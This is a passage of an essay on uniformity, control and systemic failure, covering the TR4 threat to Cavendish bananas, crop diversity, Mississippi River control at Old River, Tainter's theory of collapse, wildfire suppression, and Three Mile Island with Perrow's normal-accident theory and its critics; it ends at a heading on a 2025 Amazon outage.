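Growers of export bananas depend on uniformity more than maize farmers did. They propagate bananas from shoots or from tissue in a laboratory, so each plant is a copy of the last. *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish* (Gutiérrez, 2026) reports that one group of near-identical plants, the Cavendish, makes up more than 99 percent of world banana exports. Exporters switched to the Cavendish in the mid-twentieth century because an earlier strain of Panama disease, which is caused by a soil fungus, was destroying the previous export variety, the Gros Michel.

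A newer strain, Tropical Race 4 (TR4), kills the Cavendish too. The fungus enters through the roots and blocks the vessels that carry water. It travels in irrigation water and in mud on boots, tools and tyres. There is no cure, and the spores can survive in soil for more than thirty years (Teleamazonas, *Alerta por hongo Fusarium en Ecuador*, 2026). Maize farmers could solve the problem of 1970 by buying different seed the following spring, but a banana grower with infected soil may not be able to grow Cavendish on that land again for decades.

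The strain reached Taiwan in 1967, and in 2015 it affected more than 15,000 hectares of Cavendish on Mindanao in the Philippines. It reached Latin America and the Caribbean, which supply about 75 percent of world banana exports, much later. FreshPlaza's *Switching to Fairtrade bananas helps growers prevent the spread of TR4* dates the first confirmed cases to 2019 in Colombia, 2021 in Peru and 2023 in Venezuela. Ecuador, the largest exporter, followed in 2025.

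In July 2026, Ecuador confirmed a second site infected with TR4, next to the first in the southern province of El Oro. The government responded with a nationwide contingency plan (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*). The country has 340,000 hectares in production. Researchers at an Ecuadorian university projected losses of up to $8.3 billion over thirty years if the fungus spreads severely, but infection at two neighbouring sites is still far from severe spread.

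Breeders have slowly found partial substitutes. Taiwanese researchers collected shoots from plants that seemed to suffer less, raised thousands of plantlets from them and planted these in infected soil to see which survived. *Banana threat* (Lee, 2026) reports that farmers first planted a resistant Cavendish for harvest in 1992, 25 years after the fungus arrived. More than 80 percent of Taiwan's banana farms are still infected, so growers there live with the disease. China has a resistant variety called Zhongre No. 1, but FreshPlaza's *TR4 disease threatens banana production across global markets* quotes a warning that the plants can still catch the fungus and spread it. The fruit company Chiquita now claims to have a Cavendish that breeders can cross with other bananas, which has been very hard to do with a seedless plant. If the claim holds up, breeders could use it to start developing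 a replacement, but growers do not have one yet.

The Cavendish banana fits the ten-field example less well than maize does, although people often use it to illustrate sudden collapse. The fungus that attacks it spreads in mud, infecting fields one after another, and took 58 years to get from Taiwan to Ecuador, so quarantine has a chance of working. But the losses add up, because an infected field does not recover the next year.

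### What uniform varieties have gained

Farmers accepted uniform crops because these crops produced far more food. Duvick (1984), in *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, reports that US maize yields had risen by an average of 3 percent a year for fifty years, more than quadrupling. The National Research Council attributes about half of the yield gains in major US crops to better varieties, and the rest to fertilizer, weed control and other changes in farming. At 3 percent growth a year, a 16 percent fall returns yields to their level about six years earlier. Even one epidemic like that of 1970 every decade would have reduced harvests much less than giving up the hybrids.

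But hybrids could produce high yields without T cytoplasm, which had saved seed companies the cost of detasseling. The record harvest of 1972 came from uniform hybrids that lacked it. The yield gains are therefore a good argument for hybrids but a weak one for putting the same cytoplasm in nearly all of them.

Diversity does not guarantee safety either. The American chestnut was a genetically varied wild species, but an imported fungus virtually destroyed it because the trees shared a susceptibility. The National Research Council regards such cases as unusual, but they show why a general count of genetic differences can mislead, since the chestnuts differed from one another in many genes, as did the maize hybrids.

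A country can also spread its risk by growing more kinds of crop. In *National food production stabilized by crop diversity* (2019), Delphine Renard and David Tilman compared harvest records from many countries and found that those with more diverse crops had steadier total harvests from year to year. Egli and colleagues replied in 2020 that the steadiness comes from asynchrony, meaning that different crops have bad years at different times. On that view, adding a crop that fails in the same droughts as the existing ones does little good, just as a second variety with the same weakness would do little for the uniform region. Because the countries compared also differ in climate, wealth and farming methods, it is hard to be sure how much steadier any one country's harvest would become if it diversified. The evidence also concerns diversity between crops, and a country could grow thirty crops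 and still have all its maize on one cytoplasm.

### Gene banks and staggered varieties

Gene banks store seed from old varieties and wild relatives, so that breeders can look for resistance when their own plants have none. This keeps varieties from disappearing when farmers stop planting them. It doesn't make the crop in the field more diverse, and it can't help in the season when a new disease arrives. Breeders also use gene banks less than one might expect. The National Research Council found that the records often contain too little information about each sample, so breeders have to test large numbers almost blindly. A breeder who finds a useful gene must then cross it into modern plants repeatedly to remove the poor traits that came with it. In the 1980s, less than 1 percent of the ancestry of US hybrid maize came from outside North America.

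In Duvick's 1981 survey, 64 percent of maize breeders said genetic vulnerability was not a serious problem in their crop, and 5 percent said it was. They trusted that they had new lines in reserve and could quickly replace a failing one. A successful variety of a major crop stayed in wide use for about seven years on average, so a fungus that adapted to it would soon face a different plant. The 1970 blight supports some of this confidence. But replacing varieties over time does not limit how much of the crop is at risk in any one summer. It also fails if the new varieties share the old ones' hidden weakness. In the 1960s, breeders could have replaced all six leading maize lines and left the crop still vulnerable, if the new lines also had T cytoplasm.

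It is hard to say how much more varied the maize crop became after the blight. The share of land planted with the six most popular inbred lines fell from 71 percent in 1969 to 43 percent in 1980. But companies sold closely related hybrids under different names, and one comparison of commercial hybrids from 1981 and 1986 found no change in their diversity. By 1993 the Department of Agriculture had stopped recording how much land each variety covered, and seed companies kept their sales figures private.

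Farmers can also sow a mixture of varieties in one field, which brings the fields closer to the independent case in the calculation. In some trials, mixtures yielded at least as much as the same varieties grown separately, and their yields varied less from year to year. Processors who want a uniform product, including wheat buyers, are reluctant to accept mixed grain.

Identifying a risk does not always lead people to reduce it. In the 1970s M. W. Adams, a bean breeder who had contributed to the 1972 report, compared American dry beans on 36 chemical and agronomic traits and combined the results with the area each variety covered. He concluded that pinto beans faced the greatest danger of an epidemic and that Colorado and Wyoming were the most exposed states. In 1981 and 1982 a rust fungus cut pinto yields in the region by 25 to 50 percent. Most growers had kept planting the susceptible varieties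 until the epidemic, and several years later those varieties still covered 40 percent of the pinto land in Colorado and neighbouring parts of Nebraska and Kansas.

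## The engineered Mississippi and the rising cost of keeping control

Seed companies could abandon Texas cytoplasm within two years because they had a substitute ready, but the engineers who manage the lower Mississippi have no such alternative. They have held the river in its present course for more than sixty years, and its tendency to change course does not weaken with time. They have mostly succeeded so far, but controlling the river has become harder.

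### Why the river would move

A muddy river builds its delta out into the sea. As the delta grows, the water travels farther to fall the same height, so the channel's slope becomes gentler. Eventually the water breaks through to a shorter, steeper route and the old channel silts up. Geologists think the Mississippi has done this roughly once every thousand years.

The Mississippi's likely next route is the Atchafalaya, which branches off in central Louisiana and reaches the Gulf of Mexico in about half the distance. Because the drop is the same, this route is about twice as steep. The water flows faster and erodes the bed and banks, and the larger channel draws in more water. If this went on long enough, the Atchafalaya would take most of the Mississippi's flow, a change engineers call capture.

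People had sped up the Mississippi's shift into the Atchafalaya. In 1831 Henry Shreve, a steamboat captain, dug a shortcut across a bend where the Mississippi, Red and Atchafalaya met. Crews later cleared a huge log jam from the Atchafalaya. In 1952 the geologist Harold Fisk predicted that the Atchafalaya would capture the Mississippi by the 1970s. According to LSU Law's *Old River Control Structure*, his forecast led the government to build the works that prevented the capture, so nobody can now check whether he was right. The case resembles Merton's example of Marx, whose prediction also prompted people to act against it.

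The reason for stopping the river was economic. New Orleans, Baton Rouge and a long row of refineries and chemical plants depend on the present channel. In a 1980 study summarized by LSU Law, Raphael Kazmann and David Johnson expected that capture would end shipping to the Gulf on the old channel. They also expected salt water to move upstream and spoil the water supply for homes and factories.

### From levees to floodways

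The US Army Corps of Engineers at first relied almost entirely on levees to control the Mississippi. Its engineers reasoned that a confined river would run faster and deepen its own bed, so it would not need other outlets. In 1927 a flood overwhelmed the levees and displaced hundreds of thousands of people (Science News, *Efforts to contain Mississippi floods may have made them worse*).

The government then added floodways, which are strips of land where the Corps can release floodwater. It still built higher levees, but it no longer expected them to hold every flood. The Morganza Floodway can take up to 600,000 cubic feet per second, according to DVIDS's *Corps of Engineers provides Louisiana Governor Jeff Landry tour of Old River*. Waterways Council's *In the News* (2023) describes its opening in 2011 as only the second, and notes that the water crosses 25,000 acres of farms. Those farmers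 take on some of the risk that Baton Rouge and New Orleans avoid.

### Holding the split at Old River

Old River is the short channel left over from Shreve's bend. Since the early 1960s, the Corps has used gates there to send 70 percent of the combined flow of the Mississippi and the Red down the Mississippi, and 30 percent down the Atchafalaya. This is close to the split around 1950.

The Atchafalaya already receives all of the Red's water. If *M* is the flow arriving down the Mississippi and *R* is the flow of the Red, the Corps has to divert

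D = 0.3(*M* + *R*) − *R* = 0.3*M* − 0.7*R*

When the Mississippi carries 1,000,000 cubic feet per second and the Red carries 100,000, operators divert 230,000 from the Mississippi and leave 770,000, which is 70 percent of the two rivers' combined flow. They adjust the gates daily. Because the rule sets a percentage rather than a fixed amount, a smaller version of any upstream flood still reaches New Orleans. The gates make the river's course predictable, but its height still depends on the weather over a large part of the continent.

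The original complex had a Low Sill Structure for ordinary flows and an Overbank Structure for floods. Both began operating in 1962, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Old River Control*. During the 1973 flood, the current dug a large hole in front of the Low Sill and under its gates, and only emergency repairs kept the structure from collapsing, according to The Waterways Journal's *Old River Low Sill Control Structure Dewatering Contract Awarded To McMillen Inc*. The Corps also opened Morganza for the first time to take pressure off the Low Sill, as Historical Marker Project's *Old River Control Complex* records.

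The Corps then planned another set of gates nearby, the Auxiliary Structure, to reduce the flow through the damaged structure. The Louisiana Water Resources Research Institute (1980) put the cost at about $200 million and considered the threat of a major diversion real and immediate. The Auxiliary Structure opened in 1986. In March 2019 the complex withstood its second-highest flood on record, though Weather Underground's *America's Achilles Heel* (2019) still raised concerns about its long-term survival.

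Upkeep is expensive too. In 2023 the Corps awarded a $34.2 million contract for a steel system that would let engineers pump the Low Sill dry and inspect it, for the first time since 1987. The Corps scheduled the work for the low-water season of 2024. In its advance notice, *Mississippi River & Tributaries, Old River Low Sill Structure (ORLLS)* (2023), it asked for divers, instruments to track settling and water pressure, and access to take core samples. Given the 1973 flood, the engineers understandably wanted to examine the foundations as well as the gates.

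### Building behind the levee

Levees encourage people to build on the land they protect. The American geographer Gilbert White described this in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), and later writers named it the levee effect. Suppose a flood has probability *p* each year and would destroy property worth *V*. The expected yearly loss is

L = *pV*

If a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and the property behind it then grows from $10 million to $100 million, the expected loss is still $1 million a year, because floods are a tenth as likely but ten times as costly. A family that lives behind the levee for thirty years has a 74 percent chance of not seeing a flood in that time (0.99³⁰), so it will probably conclude from experience that the land is safe. The region with uniform crops looked safe for the same reason.

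People get homes, farms and wages from the extra building, so a levee that allows ten times as much property with the same expected losses may well be worth having. But the extra property also means that a failure would do far more damage, and it makes the levee much harder to give up.

### A changing bed and higher floods

Confining a river changes its bed, as the engineers who favoured levees alone argued, but the bed does not scour everywhere. Colonel Cullen Jones (2025), in *New Orleans District Update*, told Louisiana's coastal authority that sediment between Vicksburg and Red River Landing was reducing the channel's capacity and raising water levels. A U.S. Army Corps of Engineers sediment study found that low-water levels had risen about two feet over the long term, which could reduce the protection from nearby levees. At Old River, deposits that had built up since a hydropower plant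 started running there endangered the operation of the Low Sill and Auxiliary structures.

*Cliff Notes for Corps Speak*, in The Leland Progress, goes further. It claims that a flood smaller than the one the system is supposed to carry would now overtop hundreds of miles of levees, and cites a 2019 Corps study of water levels. Although this is an opinion piece, the loss of capacity it alleges is consistent with what Jones reported.

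To measure how much engineering has enlarged floods, researchers need a record from before the engineering, but river gauges go back only about 150 years. In *Climatic control of Mississippi River flood hazard amplified by river engineering* (2018), Munoz, Giosan and colleagues reconstructed earlier floods from sediment. They took cores from three oxbow lakes, which are bends that the river abandoned in about 1500, 1722 and 1776. Big floods wash coarser grains into these lakes, so the team compared grain size with the discharge of measured floods and used that relationship to estimate the size of older ones. They also checked tree rings, because a tree that stands in floodwater during the growing season forms abnormal wood that year. Where the combined record overlapped with the gauge record, the two agreed closely on how often floods came (a correlation of 0.90).

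The team then compared the 100-year flood, which has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year, across two periods. It was 20 ± 7 percent larger in the gauge record of 1897–2015 than in the reconstruction for 1500–1800. To separate the effect of climate, they used the earlier period to fit a model that predicts flood size from North Atlantic surface temperature. The model implied that without human changes the 100-year flood would have grown by only 5 ± 6 percent. They attributed the rest, about 75 percent of the increase, to changes in the river and its basin, mainly the straightened, leveed channel.

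The 75 percent estimate looks less certain than the finding that floods grew. If the two errors are independent, the human part is 15 ± 9 percentage points. The climate model accounted for only about a third of the variation in the older floods, and estimates from mud may understate extremes that a gauge would record. Munoz and colleagues also accept that farming may have contributed, although it spread across the basin before floods exceeded the climate model's predictions. Climate still strongly affects when floods come. Over five centuries, they were more frequent when El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, was more frequent.

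Jones credited the Mississippi levee system with preventing $114 of damage for every federal dollar spent on building, running and maintaining it. Both findings can be true, because a river can carry bigger floods and still do less damage if the levees hold, and most of the time they have. But estimates of damage prevented usually assume that today's property would be on the floodplain even without the flood-control works. People would have built much less there without levees, so the figure probably includes damage to property that is there only because of them. It also counts only federal spending.

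Some of the costs appear farther downstream. Levees keep mud out of the delta's wetlands, and Munoz and colleagues note that the engineering has sped up the loss of coastal land, and that this loss then requires more flood works and restoration. Louisiana and a local levee district have already spent more than $1 billion on one coastal levee system, Morganza to the Gulf.

In his last book, *In Praise of Floods* (2025), published after his death, James Scott argues that a river includes its floodplain, wetlands and side channels, and that the yearly flood is part of how it works. The water spreads silt, refills wetlands and lets fish feed and breed outside the main channel. People call the flood a disaster largely because they have settled where it goes. Scott's main example is the Ayeyarwady in Myanmar, and his argument is easier to accept there than in New Orleans, where restoring the flood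 would mean moving a city. It still shows that estimates of the damage prevented by flood control are incomplete, because they rarely include the lost benefits of floods.

### Changing the 70/30 rule

If the fixed split contributes to the trouble, the Corps could change it. In the Delta Democrat-Times' *Nimrod talks river scenarios*, Mississippi levee engineer Peter Nimrod described model runs in which splits of 60/40 and 50/50 lowered water levels near Old River and slightly at Natchez, but not at Vicksburg, farther upstream. He warned that sending much more water down the Atchafalaya would worsen flooding and erosion there and leave less in the Mississippi for ships and for holding back salt water.

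Jones presented a "dynamic" split that would vary with conditions. At high water it could reduce how often the Corps has to open the Bonnet Carré Spillway above New Orleans, and at low water it could keep more flow in the shipping channel. This seems more promising than a different fixed share, but operators would probably have to forecast the river, which a fixed share doesn't require, and defend their forecasts to whoever got the extra water.

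The Corps was examining such options in a five-year, $25 million study of the lower river. It suspended the study in 2025 after that year's plan gave it no money, according to The Waterways Journal's *Corps' Mississippi River 'Mega-Study' On Hold*. That July, Representative Troy Carter's office asked for *$7.5 million for the Lower Mississippi River Comprehensive Management Study* (2025). The Corps' 2026 work plan includes $5.2 million for a separate study of streamflow data, meant to improve its "basic understanding" of the lower river, according to Agri-Pulse's *Army Corps aims to make headway on projects under proposed work plan*. A 2026 water bill from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee has a section on the suspended study.

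Jones listed $485 million for the New Orleans District in fiscal 2025, about 94 percent of it for operating and maintaining existing works, including shipping channels.

### Tainter's curve

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter offers a general theory of why control takes more and more resources. He treats societies as organizations for solving problems. They usually solve them by becoming more complex, adding offices, specialists, rules and equipment that take labour and energy to run year after year. People sensibly try the easy, general solutions before the difficult ones, so later additions tend to take more resources and achieve less.

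A society far along this path has little in reserve when something goes badly wrong. Some of its members may also find themselves better off without the central organization they pay for. A severe shock can then cause collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid loss of complexity. His best-known case is Rome. Plunder paid for the early conquests, but later emperors had to pay for the defense of long frontiers mostly out of each year's harvest. They raised taxes and put less silver in the coins, while their subjects got, at best, the same security as before.

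On a graph, total benefit rises steeply at first as complexity increases, then flattens, and finally falls. In this invented example, each layer of organization costs 10 units:

| Layers | Total cost | Total benefit | Benefit added by the last layer | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 65 | 25 | 45 |
| 3 | 30 | 78 | 13 | 48 |
| 4 | 40 | 84 | 6 | 44 |
| 5 | 50 | 84 | 0 | 34 |
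| 6 | 60 | 80 | −4 | 20 |

The society should stop at three layers. With four, it still gets an average of 2.1 units of benefit per unit of cost, but the fourth layer returns only 0.6. The Corps' figure of $114 is also an average, so even if it is accurate, Congress can learn very little from it about whether the next project is worth its cost. An added layer can even reduce the total benefit, for instance when a safety device causes failures of its own.

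The Auxiliary Structure is an awkward case for Tainter because it came late and yet, if it kept the Mississippi from changing course, was a bargain at $200 million. Tainter could answer that it only preserved what Louisiana already had. Both descriptions are fair, and they use different baselines. The structure's return was enormous compared with losing the river, partly because decades of control had led people to build so much along the banks. But Louisiana was also spending more to keep the same river than it had in 1963, when the original complex was new.

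In *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), Tainter, Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo looked for his curve of diminishing returns in US patents from 1974 to 2005. They found that patents per inventor fell by more than 20 percent while the teams behind the patents grew. This fits his theory, since the easier discoveries should come first. But patents vary in value. If larger teams make more valuable inventions, each inventor may contribute as much as before despite producing fewer patents. The data also cover only invention, which is one of the ways a society solves problems, so they are weak evidence about dams or armies.

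The main objection is that the curve can shift. If a new source of energy halves the cost of each layer in the table to 5 units, the fourth layer becomes worth adding. Coal and oil did something like this for industrial societies, and a good invention can also make a layer worth adding by raising its benefit. Tainter accepts this but replies that such a shift delays the problem and has to come when a society needs it, which is why a decline in the productivity of research would matter to him. He also accepts that societies can simplify on purpose, as he thinks the Byzantine Empire did in the seventh century, when it lost much of its territory and could no longer pay for its army in the old way.

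A more damaging objection, and I think the one readers are most likely to raise, is that nobody has a good independent measure of complexity or of its benefits.

A historian who already knows that an empire fell can usually find offices and taxes that had come to cost more than they returned. Rome also had plagues, civil wars and invaders, and the theory gives no way to tell how much each factor contributed to the fall. It is more useful for asking whether the next layer of control is worth adding than for predicting when a society will fail.

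### Fire suppression and the loss of variation

In *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (1996), the ecologists C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe explain the rising cost differently, arguing that control itself makes the managed system more fragile. An agency reduces some natural variation, such as floods, fires or insect outbreaks, and at first it succeeds. People then invest, expecting the calm to last, and the agency focuses on controlling more efficiently. Meanwhile the system loses its ability to absorb shocks, so a disturbance it would once have survived does much more damage. Holling and Meffe recommend that managers keep as much of the natural range of variation as they can.

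In Tainter's theory, reducing the resources that control requires helps, at least for a while. If Holling and Meffe are right, though, it may make matters worse, because managers can then suppress more of the variation that kept the system resilient.

Wildfire in the American West is one of the clearer examples of the rising cost of keeping control. In 1935 the US Forest Service told its crews to control every fire by 10 a.m. the day after someone reported it. In dry pine forests, frequent small fires had cleared brush and young trees. Without those fires, fuel built up, and the fires that did escape became hotter and harder to stop. By its own account, the agency spent 16 percent of its budget on fire in 1995 and more than half in 2015.

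A warmer, drier climate and the cost of defending new houses near forests also explain part of that increase. Suppression matters less in cold, high forests, where fires naturally come a century or more apart and crews have therefore prevented few of them. The Forest Service gave up the ten o'clock rule in the 1970s, and it now lets some fires burn and sets others on purpose. Houses at the forest's edge make both harder, much as a new town in the Morganza Floodway would make it harder to open the gates.

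## Three Mile Island and accidents that arise from complex control systems

On 28 March 1979, equipment meant to keep a reactor steady at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania helped turn a minor fault into a partial meltdown. On the Mississippi, by contrast, control has mainly become more expensive to maintain. Engineers design every part of a nuclear reactor, so one might expect it to produce fewer surprises than the river and forests that the Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service try to control.

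### From a pump failure to a stuck valve

The reactor had two water circuits. In the primary circuit, water flowed through the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling, then passed its heat to the second circuit in the steam generators. Steam from the second circuit drove the turbine. A tank on the primary circuit, the pressurizer, held steam above water and kept the pressure steady. Operators also used the water level in this tank to judge whether water covered the core. They had no instrument for the level in the reactor vessel because the vessel was always full in normal operation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

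Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The turbine shut down automatically. With less heat leaving the primary circuit, its pressure rose, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let out steam. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay continued to produce about 6 percent of the earlier heat, so the core still needed cooling.

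Up to this point the plant had responded as its designers intended. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. But the light indicated only the command sent to the valve, not its position. Cooling water escaped through the open valve for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes.

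The backup supply to the steam generators had also failed. Three emergency pumps started, but a valve was closed on each of the two lines they fed. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two lights showing that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. After eight minutes, another operator, Craig Faust, found the valves closed and opened them. The delay made little difference to the reactor, but it distracted the crew while about 100 alarms were going off. Faust later told investigators that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

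### Why the operators cut back the cooling water

Two minutes into the accident, the pressure fell sharply and emergency pumps began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the primary circuit. This was the right response to a leak. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, because they would then struggle to control the pressure and might damage the system. So one of them, Edward Frederick, shut off one pump and reduced the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

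The high water level in the pressurizer was misleading. Water in the reactor soon began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up into the pressurizer, so the tank looked full while the reactor was emptying. A manager who arrived at 4:45 said he had never before seen a high level together with low pressure.

The operators had some evidence of a leak. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, and a written procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. But a small leak had kept the pipe near that temperature for some time, and the crew expected it to be hotter after the valve had briefly opened. They attributed the reading to leftover heat, although the recorded temperature reached 285°F. An alarm also warned of water collecting at the bottom of the containment building.

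Soon after 5 a.m., the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators again followed their training and switched the pumps off to protect them, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core. At 6:22 someone finally had a backup valve closed, which ended the leak. It is unclear who thought of closing it. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested it, and another time that he and his fellow operators could think of nothing else to try.

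The operators believed that the relief valve was closed, so it was reasonable for them to cut the emergency water and stop the coolant pumps. That belief became harder to defend as the morning went on, because the heat in the pipe, the water on the floor and the low pressure all pointed to a leak. Still, the crew had to pick these signs out of many others, and their training had not prepared them for this combination. Like any regulator, operators can correct only the problems they can recognize.

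More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held. The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average of about 1 millirem of extra radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* (Marsh, 2023) puts the cost at $973 million.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow used Three Mile Island to argue that some accidents result from how a system is built. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes him: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures at the plant, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them, but not the way all four interacted.

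Perrow describes systems at risk by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways operators did not foresee. A chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault in the first can appear as a strange reading in the second. On an assembly line, which is more linear, a breakdown in the middle stops the work but does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads from one part to the next faster than people can step in. The steps must happen in a fixed order and can't be delayed, and there is little slack.

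Designers can't check every interaction between failures because there are too many possible combinations. A plant with 1,000 parts has 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. If each part independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty at any given moment, there is an 8 percent chance that three or more are faulty at once. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can study 166 million of them in advance to find the ones that aren't.

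Perrow placed industries and organizations on a chart with these two properties as its axes. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes how he thought managers should organize each kind. The table combines his chart with these recommendations.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, railways: centralize | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions: centralize and decentralize |
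| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, post offices: either works | Universities, research firms: decentralize |

Systems in the top right cell place contradictory demands on the people who run them. When failures interact in a way nobody expected, only the people close to the equipment are likely to work out what is happening, so they need the freedom to depart from the rules. But when failures spread within seconds, there is no time for discussion, and everyone has to carry out a drilled response designed by someone with a view of the whole system. Perrow doubted that an organization could do both. The crew at Three Mile Island quickly carried out their drilled responses, which were wrong for that accident.

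Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable. He called these accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's properties, though they may be very rare. Where an accident could kill hundreds of people, he wanted society to abandon the technology, scale it back, or redesign it with simpler interactions and looser coupling.

Perrow's theory covers fewer disasters than its reputation suggests. He says that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not truly system accidents, because people made large and avoidable mistakes in each. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), however, describes all three as perfect confirmations of his warnings.

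One could say something similar about Three Mile Island. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, notes that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. Perrow also thought the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. But he claimed that greater care would only have postponed one, and a single accident at a carelessly run plant can't establish that.

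### Safeguards that add new risks

The usual way to make a system more dependable is to add backups. Suppose that each of two backups fails when needed with probability *p*, and that a fraction β of these failures comes from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is

P = β*p* + (1 − β)²*p*²

If two backups each fail 1 percent of the time, and they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each backup's failures have a shared cause, both fail about once in 900 times. A third backup exposed to the same cause would barely help. The same reasoning applies to spruce trees that die together from a shared cause.

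At Three Mile Island, a test meant to make sure the emergency pumps would work may have disabled them. NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, lists the closure of both emergency water lines first among six failures. Workers had closed the valves on both lines to test the pumps two days before the accident, and one of the likeliest explanations for why the valves were still closed is that nobody reopened them.

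Backups can also encourage people to take risks. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that this happened before the loss of Challenger. Managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because each joint in the shuttle's boosters had a second rubber seal. The first seal then failed, which led the second to fail.

SINTEF points out that an automatic feedback control keeps readings normal by compensating for faults, so it may hide a fault until it can no longer compensate. Operators who rarely run the process by hand also lose the practical knowledge, or mētis, that they need when the automation fails. Adding more written procedures than workers can follow leads them to break some quietly, and the written rules gradually stop matching how the plant runs.

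### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

Some organizations run dangerous operations for years with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied several of these high-reliability organizations, including aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. They found that people there worried constantly about failure, reported small problems and were reluctant to simplify what they saw. On a carrier, at least three people share control of how the gear that stops a landing plane is set.

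They also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma. A first-hand recollection in *Organizing for Reliability* describes organizations with different lines of authority for normal, busy and emergency periods. An aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, but even the most junior sailor can call off a landing.

Leveson, a systems engineer, and her colleagues accept these observations but doubt that other organizations can copy the practices. A sailor can stop a landing on a carrier without knowing the wider situation, because there is little traffic nearby and calling off a landing is almost always safe. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to planes taking off from another runway. The researchers who made the observations also watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. And because they chose organizations with good records,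 they could not show that the practices had caused those records.

Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the airspace into sectors with few links between them and kept planes far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. These measures simplify air traffic, as planting a single species simplifies a forest or field, but they keep failures apart, whereas a single species lets them spread. A drawback is that the system had hardly changed in thirty years, and its managers had been unable to introduce new technology safely to relieve crowded skies.

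The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, many of which he found in formerly classified archives. In a conference summary, *Limits of safety*, he reports that extra safety devices often produced hidden failures with a shared cause, and that the organizations failed to learn from close calls because of the interests of groups within them. Perrow considers these findings a victory for his theory. But no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and Leveson and colleagues observe that a near miss can be read as evidence of either luck or good defences. To tell which, one would need to know how many safeguards remained between each near miss and an explosion.

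### Vague categories and the difference between reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow's chart. He defines complexity and coupling mostly through examples and gives a whole industry one position, although two reactors can have very different designs. In a footnote, he concedes that he may have judged some systems complex partly because he knew they had many accidents, in which case the chart can't explain those accidents.

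They add that the chart predicts badly, because commercial aircraft have few accidents while mines and refineries have many. This objection is only partly fair. Perrow lists chemical plants, which resemble refineries, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. He also distinguishes system accidents from the far more common accidents in which a single part fails, and most mining accidents are single-part failures. A fair test would count system accidents separately, which requires a definition precise enough for two investigators to agree on.

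Another criticism of both sides is that they confuse reliability with safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A factory can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours. NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how a system can fail even when every part is reliable. Its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. A second copy of the same software would have done the same.

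Leveson and colleagues recommend removing hazards and unnecessary connections before adding backups. They think Perrow overlooked these options when he concluded that safety measures always add complexity.

### What the airline record can test

Airlines look like a good test of Perrow's theory because he classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled systems. Crashes have become rarer over the long run, even as airlines have come to depend on more automation. This is strong evidence against a pessimistic reading of Perrow, in which people can do little to make such systems safer.

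A better safety record does not refute the claim that some accidents will still happen. Suppose airlines make 30 million flights a year and each flight has a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. We should then expect three fatal accidents a year. If flying becomes ten times safer, we should expect one about every three years, with a 95 percent chance of at least one in a decade. The same record is therefore consistent with both theories.

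Perrow can also argue that aviation moved out of the dangerous corner of his chart. He notes that parts interact more simply in a jet engine than in a piston engine, and that fixed routes and separation rules loosened the coupling between planes. That seems a fair description, but it makes his theory less pessimistic, since engineers can do the same elsewhere. Airlines also have advantages that nuclear plants lack. They make so many flights that investigators can learn from many small failures, and one crash does not make a region uninhabitable.

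### The Amazon outage of October 2025

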